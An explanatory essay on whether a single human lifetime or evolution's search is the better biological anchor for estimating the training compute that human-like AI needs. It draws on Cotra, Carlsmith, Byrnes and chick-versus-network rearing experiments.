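# Is a single human the right reference point for the computation that human-like AI needs?

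## What does it mean to measure AI against a human in units of computation?

A biological anchor is a quantity from biology that a forecaster uses as the starting point for estimating how much computation it will take to train an AI system with roughly human abilities. The reasoning is that the human brain is a working example of general intelligence, so the computation that went into making one should give some indication of what an AI would need. That computation can be counted as the activity of a single brain from birth to adulthood, which comes to about 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), or as the activity of every nervous system since the first neurons. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated the latter at about 10^41 operations in a 2020 report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*.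 The larger figure is 10^17 times the smaller one.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and the cost of training

These figures are in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals, such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.5. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second, so it measures speed rather than a total. Confusing the two units invalidates the comparison between AI and a human. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s, which is a plausible speed, performs 10^15 FLOP in one second. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study that informed Cotra's, reports that the V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, runs at up to 10^14 FLOP/s.

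An AI system also uses computation in two separate ways, for training and for running. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of Cotra's report, gives the example of a photo app that tells dogs from cats. Engineers start with a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers (its parameters) with random settings, and show it a labelled picture. A procedure then adjusts the numbers so that the network does slightly better on similar pictures, and the cycle repeats about a million times. The total FLOP this takes is the training compute. Running compute is the much smaller amount the trained network uses to label a new picture. For the image classifier ResNet-152, Carlsmith cites about 10^19 FLOP for training and 10^10 FLOP for each picture, a ratio of a billion. On a single V100 at top speed, training would take a little over a day and labelling a picture would take a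 ten-thousandth of a second.

Besides computation, a system needs suitable training data, enough memory, and fast enough data transfer to keep its processors from sitting idle. Cotra's method treats computation as the bottleneck, partly because it is the ingredient we can count.

### How fast is a brain?

A brain does not literally multiply decimals. What Carlsmith asked is how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform. The method he trusts most counts signals. Neurons, the brain's main signalling cells, send electrical pulses to one another across junctions, the synapses, and a pulse that arrives at a synapse makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire in turn. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, his shorter account of the work, supplies the ingredients:

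10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 pulses per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per pulse = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

One FLOP per pulse covers the simplest model, in which each pulse adds a fixed weight to the receiving neuron's running total. The extra factor of a hundred leaves room for complications. Determining whether each neuron fires also takes computation. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for about 10^11 neurons gives the same total range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks that learning plausibly fits within this range too. He considers it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale, is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

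Some of the width comes from multiplying uncertain estimates. Synapse count is uncertain by a factor of ten, firing rate by another ten, and FLOP per pulse by a hundred, which makes a combined factor of ten thousand. (Many older estimates assumed ten pulses a second or more, which Carlsmith thinks is too high.) The more serious uncertainty is about which biological details matter. Neuroscientists cannot reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a behaving animal, and they do not know what task most circuits perform, so they cannot easily tell which simplified model would be adequate. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and their connections were mapped by 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions.

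Carlsmith's cross-checks help somewhat. One compares artificial networks that classify images with the part of the visual cortex that might do similar work, then scales up to the whole brain. This gives about 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s, close to the first range, though Carlsmith admits that two of the inputs are largely invented. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the output of the retina gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the brain higher still, at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central value. The lifetime anchor is the brain's rate multiplied by about a billion seconds of growing up, so it varies by the same factor. At Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's rate, a lifetime comes to 10^29 FLOP or more.

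Carlsmith's range still seems the better working assumption, because he asks how much computation would be enough. Simulating a brain molecule by molecule would take vastly more, but a system need not copy all of that to do what the brain does. He compares his approach to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many are enough but not whether a better engineer could use fewer. So 10^15 FLOP/s is an estimate of what would be enough, not a minimum or a measure of what the brain "really" computes, and it would not be very surprising if it were off by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

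### From running a mind to producing one

Forecasters compared computers with brains long before anyone counted the computation used in training. In the 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec guessed 10^12 operations per second for the brain. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he replaced the guess with a calculation based on the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that the result was 10^13, although Carlsmith's survey of the literature lists 10^14 for *Mind Children*.

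Moravec's later estimate, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), starts with the retina, which seems to detect edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10^14. Moravec then extended the historical fall in the price of computing and concluded that cheap machines of this power would arrive in the 2020s. The weak step is scaling up from the retina, because the retina is unusual tissue. Anders Sandberg, commenting on the paper, counted signals in the cortex instead and arrived at 10^16. Even so, Moravec's estimate of 10^14 has held up well and is comfortably within Carlsmith's range.

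Moravec's forecast date is when a computer as fast as a brain becomes affordable, and it doesn't account for the computation and engineering needed to turn that computer into a trained mind. He did expect that big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would do the training and that manufacturers would copy the results into each machine. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson pressed him on whether computing power was really what held AI back, and Moravec answered that it was the "pacing factor". He assumed that engineers could solve the remaining problems with a feasible amount of trial and error, since evolution had needed at most about 10^18 "survival experiments" and engineers had already made much of the same progress.

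Cotra's 2020 report tried to fill that gap. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), she said that forecasts in the style of Moravec's generation predicted human-level AI too soon because they underestimated how hard it is to find the right program, even with a computer able to run it. Machine learning finds the program through training, which requires running the system a great many times. Cotra therefore asked how much compute it would take to train a sufficiently capable model with the methods of 2020, and when an AI project could afford that much. Her estimate of the training compute spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

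### Outer search and inner learning

Much of that spread comes from an ambiguity about what it took to "train" a human. Inner learning takes place inside one brain, as an infant learns to walk, talk and reason over some years. But the infant starts with a brain that already has a particular layout and rules for changing with experience. Evolution found these through the outer search, the process of finding a learner, by trying a very large number of alternatives.

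Each animal's lifetime is nested inside evolution's search, which is why the two require such different amounts of computation. A mutation changes a genome, the genome builds a nervous system, and the animal lives, perhaps learns, and either leaves offspring or does not. All the computation in that life gives evolution's search one result, a test of one variant. Evolution repeats this test across whole populations for hundreds of millions of years.

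AI development has rough counterparts to evolution and childhood. Engineers choose a network's structure and learning rule, and the network then learns during a training run. But a network that starts from random numbers may lack much of what a newborn brain inherits, and its training may have to make up the difference. One can therefore compare a training run to a childhood, to evolution, or to a mixture of the two, and each comparison implies a different amount of computation.

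Those who favour the lifetime anchor think engineers can find a learning procedure as good as an infant's with little computation, so a human-like system mainly needs one childhood's worth. On the evolution anchor's view, finding the learning procedure takes most of the computation, and building a human-like learner requires redoing something like the evolutionary search that produced it.

Cotra gives neither view much weight and puts most of her probability on estimates in between, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects both her method and Moravec's. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents an argument against counting only one lifetime, which is that a human's training data includes the experience of every ancestor as well as the events of one childhood. This fairly describes where the brain's structure came from, but it doesn't follow that engineers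 would need as much computation to build an equivalent, and the opposing sides disagree about whether they would.

### Human-like at what?

A figure for training compute means little unless we know what the trained system can do, and writers on this subject have several different capabilities in mind.

One reference point is what a single person can do. Carlsmith's examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing working code within an hour, or reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. He means the abilities of an ordinary brain, not the combined abilities of the most gifted people in different fields. Cotra uses a "virtual human", a model that can do the work a human could do remotely, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply.

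Cotra, however, forecasts transformative AI, which she defines as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster, so that world output doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She thinks a virtual human would be enough for this but is not strictly necessary, because a model with gaps in its abilities and superhuman skill elsewhere might have the same effect while being somewhat less capable overall. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a stricter definition, "transformative AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which must do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. A machine with all of a person's abilities that cost $10,000 an hour to run would meet the single-person target but not theirs.

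The reference point could also be a whole research community, which Karnofsky has in mind when he writes of AI that can automate essentially all the human activities behind scientific and technological progress. No individual scientist does all of that, so matching one brain does not by itself meet the target. But every human researcher has to learn from the beginning, whereas a developer can train a system once and then run as many copies as the available hardware allows, with each copy using additional computation. If enough copies of a single-person system can divide up the work as scientists do, training one such system might be enough to get the output of many people. A lifetime's FLOP count cannot establish whether the copies can work together in this way.

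### The anchors

Cotra's report has six anchors: the lifetime anchor, the evolution anchor, three neural network anchors and the genome anchor. The neural network anchors assume a model of roughly brain size, running at ten times the brain's FLOP/s because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, and as much training data as current methods would require. They differ in horizon length, which is how much experience is needed to tell whether a change to the model improved it. This takes only a moment when the task is predicting the next word, but may take years when the task is running a company. The genome anchor assumes the same FLOP/s but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Its rationale is that evolution searched over compact instructions for building brains, and engineers might do the same more efficiently.

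The table follows the research organisation Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report, except for the unadjusted lifetime figure, which Cotra gave to Filan. *Biological Anchors* reports figures ten to a hundred times lower than the table's for the neural network anchors. The adjusted lifetime figure is Cotra's median after she allows for the inefficiency of human designs and for nobody having yet built such a system with as little computation as the unadjusted figure.

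| Anchor | What sets the training requirement | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to adulthood | 10^24 unadjusted; 10^28 adjusted |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes of experience | 10^32 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10^34 |
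| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 |
| Evolution | The activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |

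## How much computation does one human lifetime take, and why might that be enough?

The figure for the lifetime anchor comes from a single multiplication. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), the part of her report that works out each anchor, Cotra supposes that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed, this gives:

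10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This is not a lot of computation for a large company. One V100 chip running at top speed would take about 300 years to do it, but ten thousand of them would take under two weeks. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for playing the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which Cotra estimates cost roughly $1 million. A lifetime takes ten times as much computation, which would cost about $10 million at the same prices.

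The total changes as follows with the brain's speed and with the age at which we stop counting.

| Brain's speed | Total by age 18 (FLOP) | Total by age 32 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 6×10^21 | 10^22 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 6×10^23 | 10^24 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 6×10^25 | 10^26 |

Stopping the count at 18 instead of 30 reduces the total by less than half, and starting at conception would add only about 2%. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks 30 years is far more than necessary. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Byrnes, 2021), he points out that the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, and that they certainly didn't spend all that time learning efficiently. But he expects counting fewer years to change the total by less than a factor of ten, whereas the estimate of the brain's speed can change it by a factor of ten thousand.

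### Why Cotra multiplied the figure by a thousand

Cotra did not think 10^24 FLOP would be enough with the methods of 2020, even if a human lifetime is the right comparison. She gave four reasons for making a larger allowance than the tenfold one in her neural network anchors.

AI models around 2020 needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from that year, had processed about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text.

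Another is that the size of a model affects the bill twice. In Cotra's method,

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the FLOP the model uses per second of experience, H is the horizon length in seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants that describe how the number of data points grows with the number of parameters. P normally grows in proportion to F. If α is about 0.8, making the model ten times bigger multiplies F by ten and the data by about six, so the total rises about sixtyfold. Cotra rounds this to a hundredfold.

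Cotra also thinks the computation in a lifetime is more like the energy it takes to manufacture something than the energy it takes to run it. Paul Christiano, one of her advisers on the report, had briefly compared human technology with its natural counterparts and found that human artefacts tend to be 10 to 1,000 times worse in energy consumption but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in manufacturing cost. Cotra told Filan that solar panels, for example, turn sunlight into energy better than leaves do but are far more expensive to produce.

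Her remaining reason is that babies may be born with useful expectations about things like faces and objects. Giving a model the same start could take some trial and error, or some extra learning at the beginning.

Cotra chose a factor of a thousand, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words. This put her initial median at 10^27 FLOP, meaning that if the lifetime anchor is right, she gave even odds that a thousand lifetimes' worth of computation would be enough. She left a long tail of larger amounts above the median. She then reduced the probability of amounts that companies could already have afforded, ruling out anything below 10^23 FLOP and applying a discount that shrank as amounts approached 10^27. This removed about 30% of the probability and raised the median to the 10^28 FLOP that Epoch AI reports.

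Her reasons don't all fit the hypothesis she is refining. GPT-3's need for so much data is evidence that engineers in 2020 couldn't build something that learns as efficiently as a person. That counts against the lifetime anchor itself, so it is odd to also use it to estimate how much computation the anchor implies. The argument about model size comes from the neural network anchors, which are based on the assumption that bigger models need more data, but that might not be true of a learner as good as a child. Some allowance for inefficient early designs is reasonable, but a factor of ten or of ten thousand would be about as easy to defend as a factor of a thousand.

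Byrnes objects to the manufacturing comparison because he thinks it counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s already translates what neurons do into computer operations. At 5 billion FLOP per joule (a figure that Byrnes later said might be much too high), a computer would need 200 kilowatts to do a brain's worth of computation, which is already ten thousand times the roughly 20 watts that a real brain uses. It would be strange to raise this to 200 megawatts because human artefacts are generally a thousand times less efficient than natural ones.

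Byrnes is right about the hardware. But Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software, and engineers may well start with something worse than the brain's. They would then need more FLOP than Carlsmith estimates for the brain. Byrnes can leave this out only because he assumes, for the sake of argument, that engineers have already worked out how the brain learns.

On that assumption, he thinks the multiplier should be well below one. Programmers who understood the brain's learning algorithm would write it directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons. For example, thirty neurons in a ring can send a wave of activity around it, and one line of code containing a sine function can produce the same wave. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, adds the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who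 wanted to imitate the console perfectly struggled to make his program keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster, but rougher imitations had run the games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

Byrnes considers 10^14 FLOP/s more than enough to run a human-level system, which would bring the lifetime total down to 10^23. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the essay agreed with him about the number of signals in the brain but not with his conclusion about hardware. Graphics chips reach their top speeds only when they multiply dense blocks of numbers, and the brain's signals are sparse, so much of a chip's capacity could go unused. We also don't know how much of the brain's work has a shortcut as convenient as the sine function.

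### The child as an existence proof

The best argument for the lifetime anchor is that a learning algorithm that works with one lifetime's computation already exists. Every adult who can do a job began as an infant who could not speak, count or plan, and reached adult ability using one brain's computation. There are billions of such people, and each brain runs on about 20 watts. The argument holds whatever the multiplier or the exact amount of computation.

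One lifetime's computation might also be enough because adults learned most of what they know. Reading, accounting and programming are too recent for evolution to have built them in. The genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. It holds about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, while the brain has at least 10^14 synapses, or about 17,000 for every bit. The genome can contain rules for growing and adjusting the connections, but much of the remaining detail has to come from experience.

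A count of synapses overstates the contrast, because a brain doesn't store a separate fact in each one. Byrnes thinks a brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, which is still up to seventeen times what the genome can hold.

### How much of the brain starts out untrained?

In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. He means that these regions start out sending signals that help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only as they learn. They include the cortex and striatum, which together make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum, about another 10%. The brainstem and hypothalamus, deep in the brain, work from birth, and Byrnes calls them the steering subsystem. If most of an adult's brain were inherited machinery instead,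 counting only the learning would badly understate what it took to make one.

He thinks the genome supplies the rules by which connections change, the rules for producing outputs, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each area learns, so the brain is not a blank slate. By his definition, even a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms would count as learning from scratch. He also thinks that some of what we learn doesn't come from our surroundings. In his made-up example, a young bird's brainstem can tell a good song from a bad one but has no instructions for singing. Another part of the brain learns how to sing by trial and error, and we would rightly call the resulting song innate.

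Some of his evidence comes from newborns. Blumberg and Adolph, whom he cites, claimed in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth, and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. But experiments on babies are easy to misread. Two well-regarded books report that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, yet babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. A three-month-old has also had about four million waking seconds to learn, so an ability that appears at that age need not be inborn.

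Byrnes also argues from the structure of the brain. He thinks every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm, although different parts deal with vision, movement and language. This is much easier to explain if the parts start out alike and learn from different inputs than if each part has its skills built in. Similarly, one type of neural network can learn to produce text, images or music.

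He also argues from the cerebellum. Its 50 billion granule cells, which are tiny neurons on its input side, seem to combine incoming signals at random on a small scale. In a comparable structure in fruit flies, the connections differ even between genetically identical flies. If the mixing is random, the cells that receive the mixed signals can't use them until they have learned how.

Byrnes is convinced mostly because he has assumed all this for years and keeps finding satisfying explanations of other facts about the brain. That is a good reason for him to continue, but it should persuade other people much less. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject his view, because they think the cortex comes with specialised abilities. Others say that evolution has "pretrained" the cortex, so that it can do useful things from the start. Byrnes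 finds it hard to tell what neuroscientists in general believe, because he thinks most of them have never considered the question in this form.

Volume may also be a poor guide to what matters. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay by a researcher who admires Byrnes's work, describes a proposal that evolution built many highly specific cost functions into the brain. These signals train different parts of the cortex so that an animal learns exactly what it needs for its way of life. They could take up very little room and still account for much of what evolution achieved. A developer would have to supply a substitute, and the 10^24 FLOP does not include the computation needed to find one.

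*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) returns to an old scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little compute. Byrnes takes this possibility seriously, again because of the cortex, which he describes as a roughly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and accounts for most of human intelligence. The algorithm has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. This is good evidence that a fairly compact algorithm can learn to do a very wide range of things, but weaker evidence that the algorithm is easy to find, because brains had been evolving for a very long time before the short step from chimpanzees to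 humans.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI hardware, reaches a similar position. He argues that the brain is already about as energy-efficient as physics allows for a machine of its kind, and that computer chips are approaching the same limits. If so, the brain does not perform enough hidden computation to make 10^24 a wild underestimate, and computers should soon be able to match the brain. Cannell also compares animals with artificial networks by the number of operations each performs while learning, excluding the animals' evolutionary past. By his count, a roundworm performs about 10^11 operations in its life, while a small network that recognises handwritten digits takes about 10^14 to train. If ability depends on this quantity in both brains and machines, a machine that performs as many operations as a growing human should end up with roughly human abilities.

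Cannell concedes that comparing abilities is complicated, because a program that plays video games and a honey bee have only vaguely overlapping skills. Energy efficiency also measures only how much energy each operation uses, so a brain could be close to the physical limits of efficiency and still work well mostly because of a learning algorithm that was extremely hard to discover.

### Having the algorithm and finding it

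We know from children that a good enough learning algorithm exists, but not how much computation it would take to find it. Similarly, someone with the right code can open a safe in seconds, but guessing the code could take much longer. When Cotra explained the lifetime anchor to Filan, she made the budget conditional on engineers somehow being able to write down the baby's development algorithm.

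Cotra could see two ways for that to happen with methods close to those of 2020. Engineers might succeed with a much smaller model, running at a thousandth of the brain's speed or less, trained on a task that gives feedback within about ten seconds. Or they might build a model of about the brain's size and, within two to five years, find a way to train it on far less data than existing trends implied. She thought both unlikely. The small model would have to be much more efficient than anything natural selection had produced, and she knew of no plausible way to reduce the larger model's data that much. Some people had told her that a general learner would pick up the basics quickly and then teach itself more efficiently than ordinary training could. She gave their judgement some weight but did not find the argument convincing.

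Byrnes starts from different assumptions, which he says he does not entirely believe. He supposes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally unlike today's neural networks, which nobody understands yet but someone eventually will. He thinks there is at least a 25% chance that, within ten years of that discovery, developers would be training transformative systems on an industrial scale for under $10 million each. The absence of such systems today doesn't count against his estimate, since nobody has found the algorithm. He and Cotra could both be right, because she was estimating what the methods of 2020 would need and he is estimating what would be needed after a breakthrough.

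It is harder to estimate how much work the breakthrough will take. Byrnes has some reasons for optimism. A learning algorithm is much simpler than the things it learns, and researchers could copy many of its settings from neuroscience. Infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, so some of the brain's layout is probably dispensable. But Byrnes thinks it could take anywhere from five years to a hundred to understand the learning parts of the brain well enough.

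Failed attempts would also add to the total computation. Byrnes expects developers to need only one or two full-length training runs, along with many small experiments, because he believes OpenAI needed only one full run for GPT-3. If they needed a hundred full-length runs, the total would rise from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

Training could also take too long. AlphaStar's training took 14 days, so a run ten times as large would take 140 days on the same hardware. During that time the system would go through about 80 seconds of experience every second, which is possible only if the experience can be sped up. A system that had to learn by handling real objects and talking to real people might need years for each attempt, however fast its chips were. Byrnes thinks this is very unlikely and expects videos, books and simulated environments to provide nearly all of the training.

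Over a lifetime, a brain does about a billion times as much computation as it does in one second. Extrapolating from language models gives a ratio of training to running compute about ten million times higher, and Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the gap. The brain may have a much better learning algorithm, which supporters of the lifetime anchor need to be true. Alternatively, most of a newborn brain's training may have already happened through evolution.

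A similar disagreement arose in online replies to Karnofsky about Cotra's method. One participant argued that humans prove that general intelligence needs only ordinary life experience, with access to books and conversation. Another objected that humans prove this only for a learner that starts with an infant's brain. Cotra's method starts with a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, and an untrained transformer can't learn nearly as much from a lifetime's experience as an infant can. But engineers don't have to keep transformers as they are. They could study the brain and copy what evolution found, or they might discover that most of the brain's complexity is unnecessary. The objector accepted that this might happen but pointed out that the forecast would then be about new algorithms rather than computation.

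Karnofsky agreed with the objection, though he called the matter far from obvious and noted that some AI scientists take the opposite view. He expects that developers will have to train a network extensively before it can learn the way humans do. If he is right, a lifetime's 10^24 FLOP covers only the learning after that training.

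## Why might evolution, and not one lifetime, be the search that counts?

If a network needs extensive training before it can learn the way a person does, the lifetime anchor has left something out. The main objection to it goes further. Evolution performed far more computation in producing human brains than any one brain performs, so anyone asking how much computation it takes to find an intelligent mind has to count evolution's as well. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

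1. An estimate of training compute should include all the computation that developers will need to end up with a human-like system.
2. The 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime start from a newborn brain, which is already an exceptionally good learner.
3. Evolution found that brain through a search that took vastly more computation than a lifetime.
4. Developers don't have an equally good learner, and will have to find one through a search of similar cost.
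5. Therefore a lifetime's computation is far too little, and evolution's search is the better guide.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the fourth premise, which people who make this argument often leave out. A chemist may test a thousand compounds before finding a drug that works, but a second chemist who has a sample of the drug doesn't need to repeat the tests. Whether developers are more like the first chemist or the second is a separate question from how the brain came about.

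A newborn's brain could be a good learner because it already knows a lot, because its learning rules are good, or because the things it finds rewarding lead it to useful experiences. A developer would need a different amount of computation to replace each of these.

### What a newborn could inherit

Evolution could have determined which brain regions exist, how they connect, and the rules by which connections strengthen or weaken with experience. It could have supplied reward signals, such as the pleasure of food and company, which influence what an animal tries to learn. It could also have set a developmental timetable, with periods when a part of the brain changes easily and later ones when it hardly changes at all. A newborn may also already have expectations about the world, and Cotra's examples include faces, objects, how human languages work and some basic physics. Byrnes thinks most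 of the brain learns from scratch, which is compatible with all of this except built-in expectations in the cortex.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks AI researchers give learning too much credit. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), he argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome specifies, not from clever learning algorithms. A foal can walk within hours and spiders hatch ready to hunt, before either has had time to learn from millions of examples as an artificial network might. Zador thinks the genome contains compressed rules for wiring, since it can't list every connection. He calls this compression the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it may be useful, because rules short enough to fit in a genome tend to be general.

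If Zador is right, training a network has to accomplish what both evolution and childhood learning do for a human. But Zador's examples are skills like walking and hunting, which are very different from programming. A foal has to keep up with the herd almost at once, while a human baby takes about a year to walk, and a species with such a long childhood may depend much less on innate behaviour. The examples show that evolution can build in a skill, but they are much weaker evidence about how much of human reasoning it built in.

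Evolution may also have supplied our reward signals, though this is less obvious. Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) that the brain learns by improving its performance on many different cost functions, or training signals, which vary between regions and change as the animal grows up.

The genome can get sophisticated learning started by specifying only a crude signal. In one proposed example, an infant is born with a detector for events in which a moving thing sets something else in motion. Hands cause many of these events, so the detector in effect labels examples of hands for the rest of the brain. Once the infant can recognise hands, it can notice that people tend to look at what they are about to pick up, and so learn to follow another person's gaze.

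A developer who copied the cortex's learning algorithm perfectly but gave it the wrong signals might get a system that quickly learned useless things.

### Chicks and networks with the same view

A basic flaw in most comparisons between newborn animals and machines is that the two have had different experiences. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University has tried to fix this with chickens. Chicks can walk on their first day and need no parental care, as *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) points out, so researchers can control everything the chicks see from the start.

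The comparisons rely mainly on Wood's 2013 experiment. Each chick hatched in darkness and spent its first week alone in a chamber with screens for two of its walls. The only object it saw was a virtual one that rocked through 60 degrees every six seconds. Chicks imprint, meaning they become attached to something they see early in life and try to stay near it. In the second week, one screen showed the chick's object, usually from one of 11 new angles, and the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour.

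Wood made the task harder by showing the unfamiliar object from the angle at which the chick had seen its own object. On most trials, a pixel-by-pixel comparison would therefore have favoured the unfamiliar object. The chicks still scored 79% when they saw their own object from the familiar angle and 69% from new angles, compared with 50% for guessing.

Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and moved a virtual camera around it at random. For each of the four views that different chicks had grown up with, they trained neural networks on 10,000 unlabelled images from the camera. The networks recognised the object from new angles about as well as the chicks did.

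These were convolutional networks, though, whose designers took part of their structure from studies of the visual cortex. Each unit responds to a small patch of the image, and the same detectors are used everywhere in it. Some of evolution's layout was therefore present before training began. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) repeated the comparison with vision transformers, which start with no such assumptions about space. Trained on 80,000 images, all of the main models matched or beat the chicks in the easier version of the test. The convolutional networks outperformed one type of transformer by 7.3% and another by 19.6%, so the built-in layout helped but wasn't essential.

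These results count against the objection. A fairly generic learner, trained on the same views, acquired something close to the chicks' ability to recognise an object from a new angle after seeing only one object, even though that skill looks largely inborn. Chicks also get more visual data than it might seem. If a visual system learns from a new image every tenth of a second, a chick that sleeps half the time gets about 430,000 images on its first day and 3 million in a week. Lee and colleagues' networks saw 5 million images, counting repeats, because they went through their 10,000 images 500 times, mostly with small random changes. On this very rough count, chicks and networks need similar amounts of data. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) even propose that learning to see is a blind process, rather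 like evolution, that fits the visual system to whatever the newborn encounters.

However, the networks had help from labelled images, which the chicks did not have. These networks turn images into internal representations but don't walk towards an object, so the researchers added a final layer to sort the representations into two objects, and trained it on labelled images of both. In the easiest versions, the labelled images covered 10 or 11 of the 12 angles. Even with labels from a single angle, the best networks did about as well as the chicks, and in the transformer study one system scored above chance without any labels. The networks had clearly learned what they needed to tell the objects apart, but a chick also has to care which object is which and act on it.

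In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested the whole behaviour by giving learning systems virtual bodies that could move and turn. They raised 312 of these systems in virtual copies of the chicks' chambers for a million time steps each. The systems were far worse than the chicks at recognising objects from new viewpoints.

| | Chicks | Machines |
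|---|---|---|
| Average time spent near the imprinted object when the other wall was blank | 88% | 59% |
| Share that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Share that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the machines preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like what they had grown up with. The machines also ended up behaving very differently from one another despite having the same design and surroundings, whereas nearly all the chicks ended up behaving alike.

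This experiment supports the objection more than any other chick experiment that includes machines, but it doesn't establish what the machines were missing. Their vision came from a small network with only two convolutional layers. Their rewards were also an odd substitute for imprinting. A chick seeks out what it already knows, whereas all three reward systems that Pak and colleagues tried rewarded novelty, which does little to keep a machine beside the one object it has always seen. Other networks could learn to recognise the object from the same views, so the missing part may well have been motivation, as Marblestone and his co-authors might expect. The urge to stay near a familiar object probably takes up very little of a chick's genome, but someone building an artificial chick would still have to know about it or discover it.

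### Learning before birth

Chicks also have at least one expectation they can't have learned from watching objects. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, tested whether chicks behave as if an object still exists when it goes out of sight. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought human infants lack this expectation until eight or nine months, because younger infants don't search for hidden objects. Later researchers used easier tasks and found signs of it within the first few months.

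Wood and colleagues raised eight chicks with a single object in a virtual room where nothing ever blocked their view of it. In the test, two screens rose from the floor and the object moved behind one of them. All eight chicks spent more of the next minute near the correct screen. In a harder version, one of the screens moved in front of the object and carried it away, so the chick had to work out where it had gone. Seven of the eight passed this version too.

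In a second experiment, four chicks grew up in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. They saw this thousands of times. When the researchers tested them, all four still went to the screen that the object had moved behind, as did four chicks raised in a normal virtual world. Four chicks per group is a very small sample, although the result was statistically clear for every bird.

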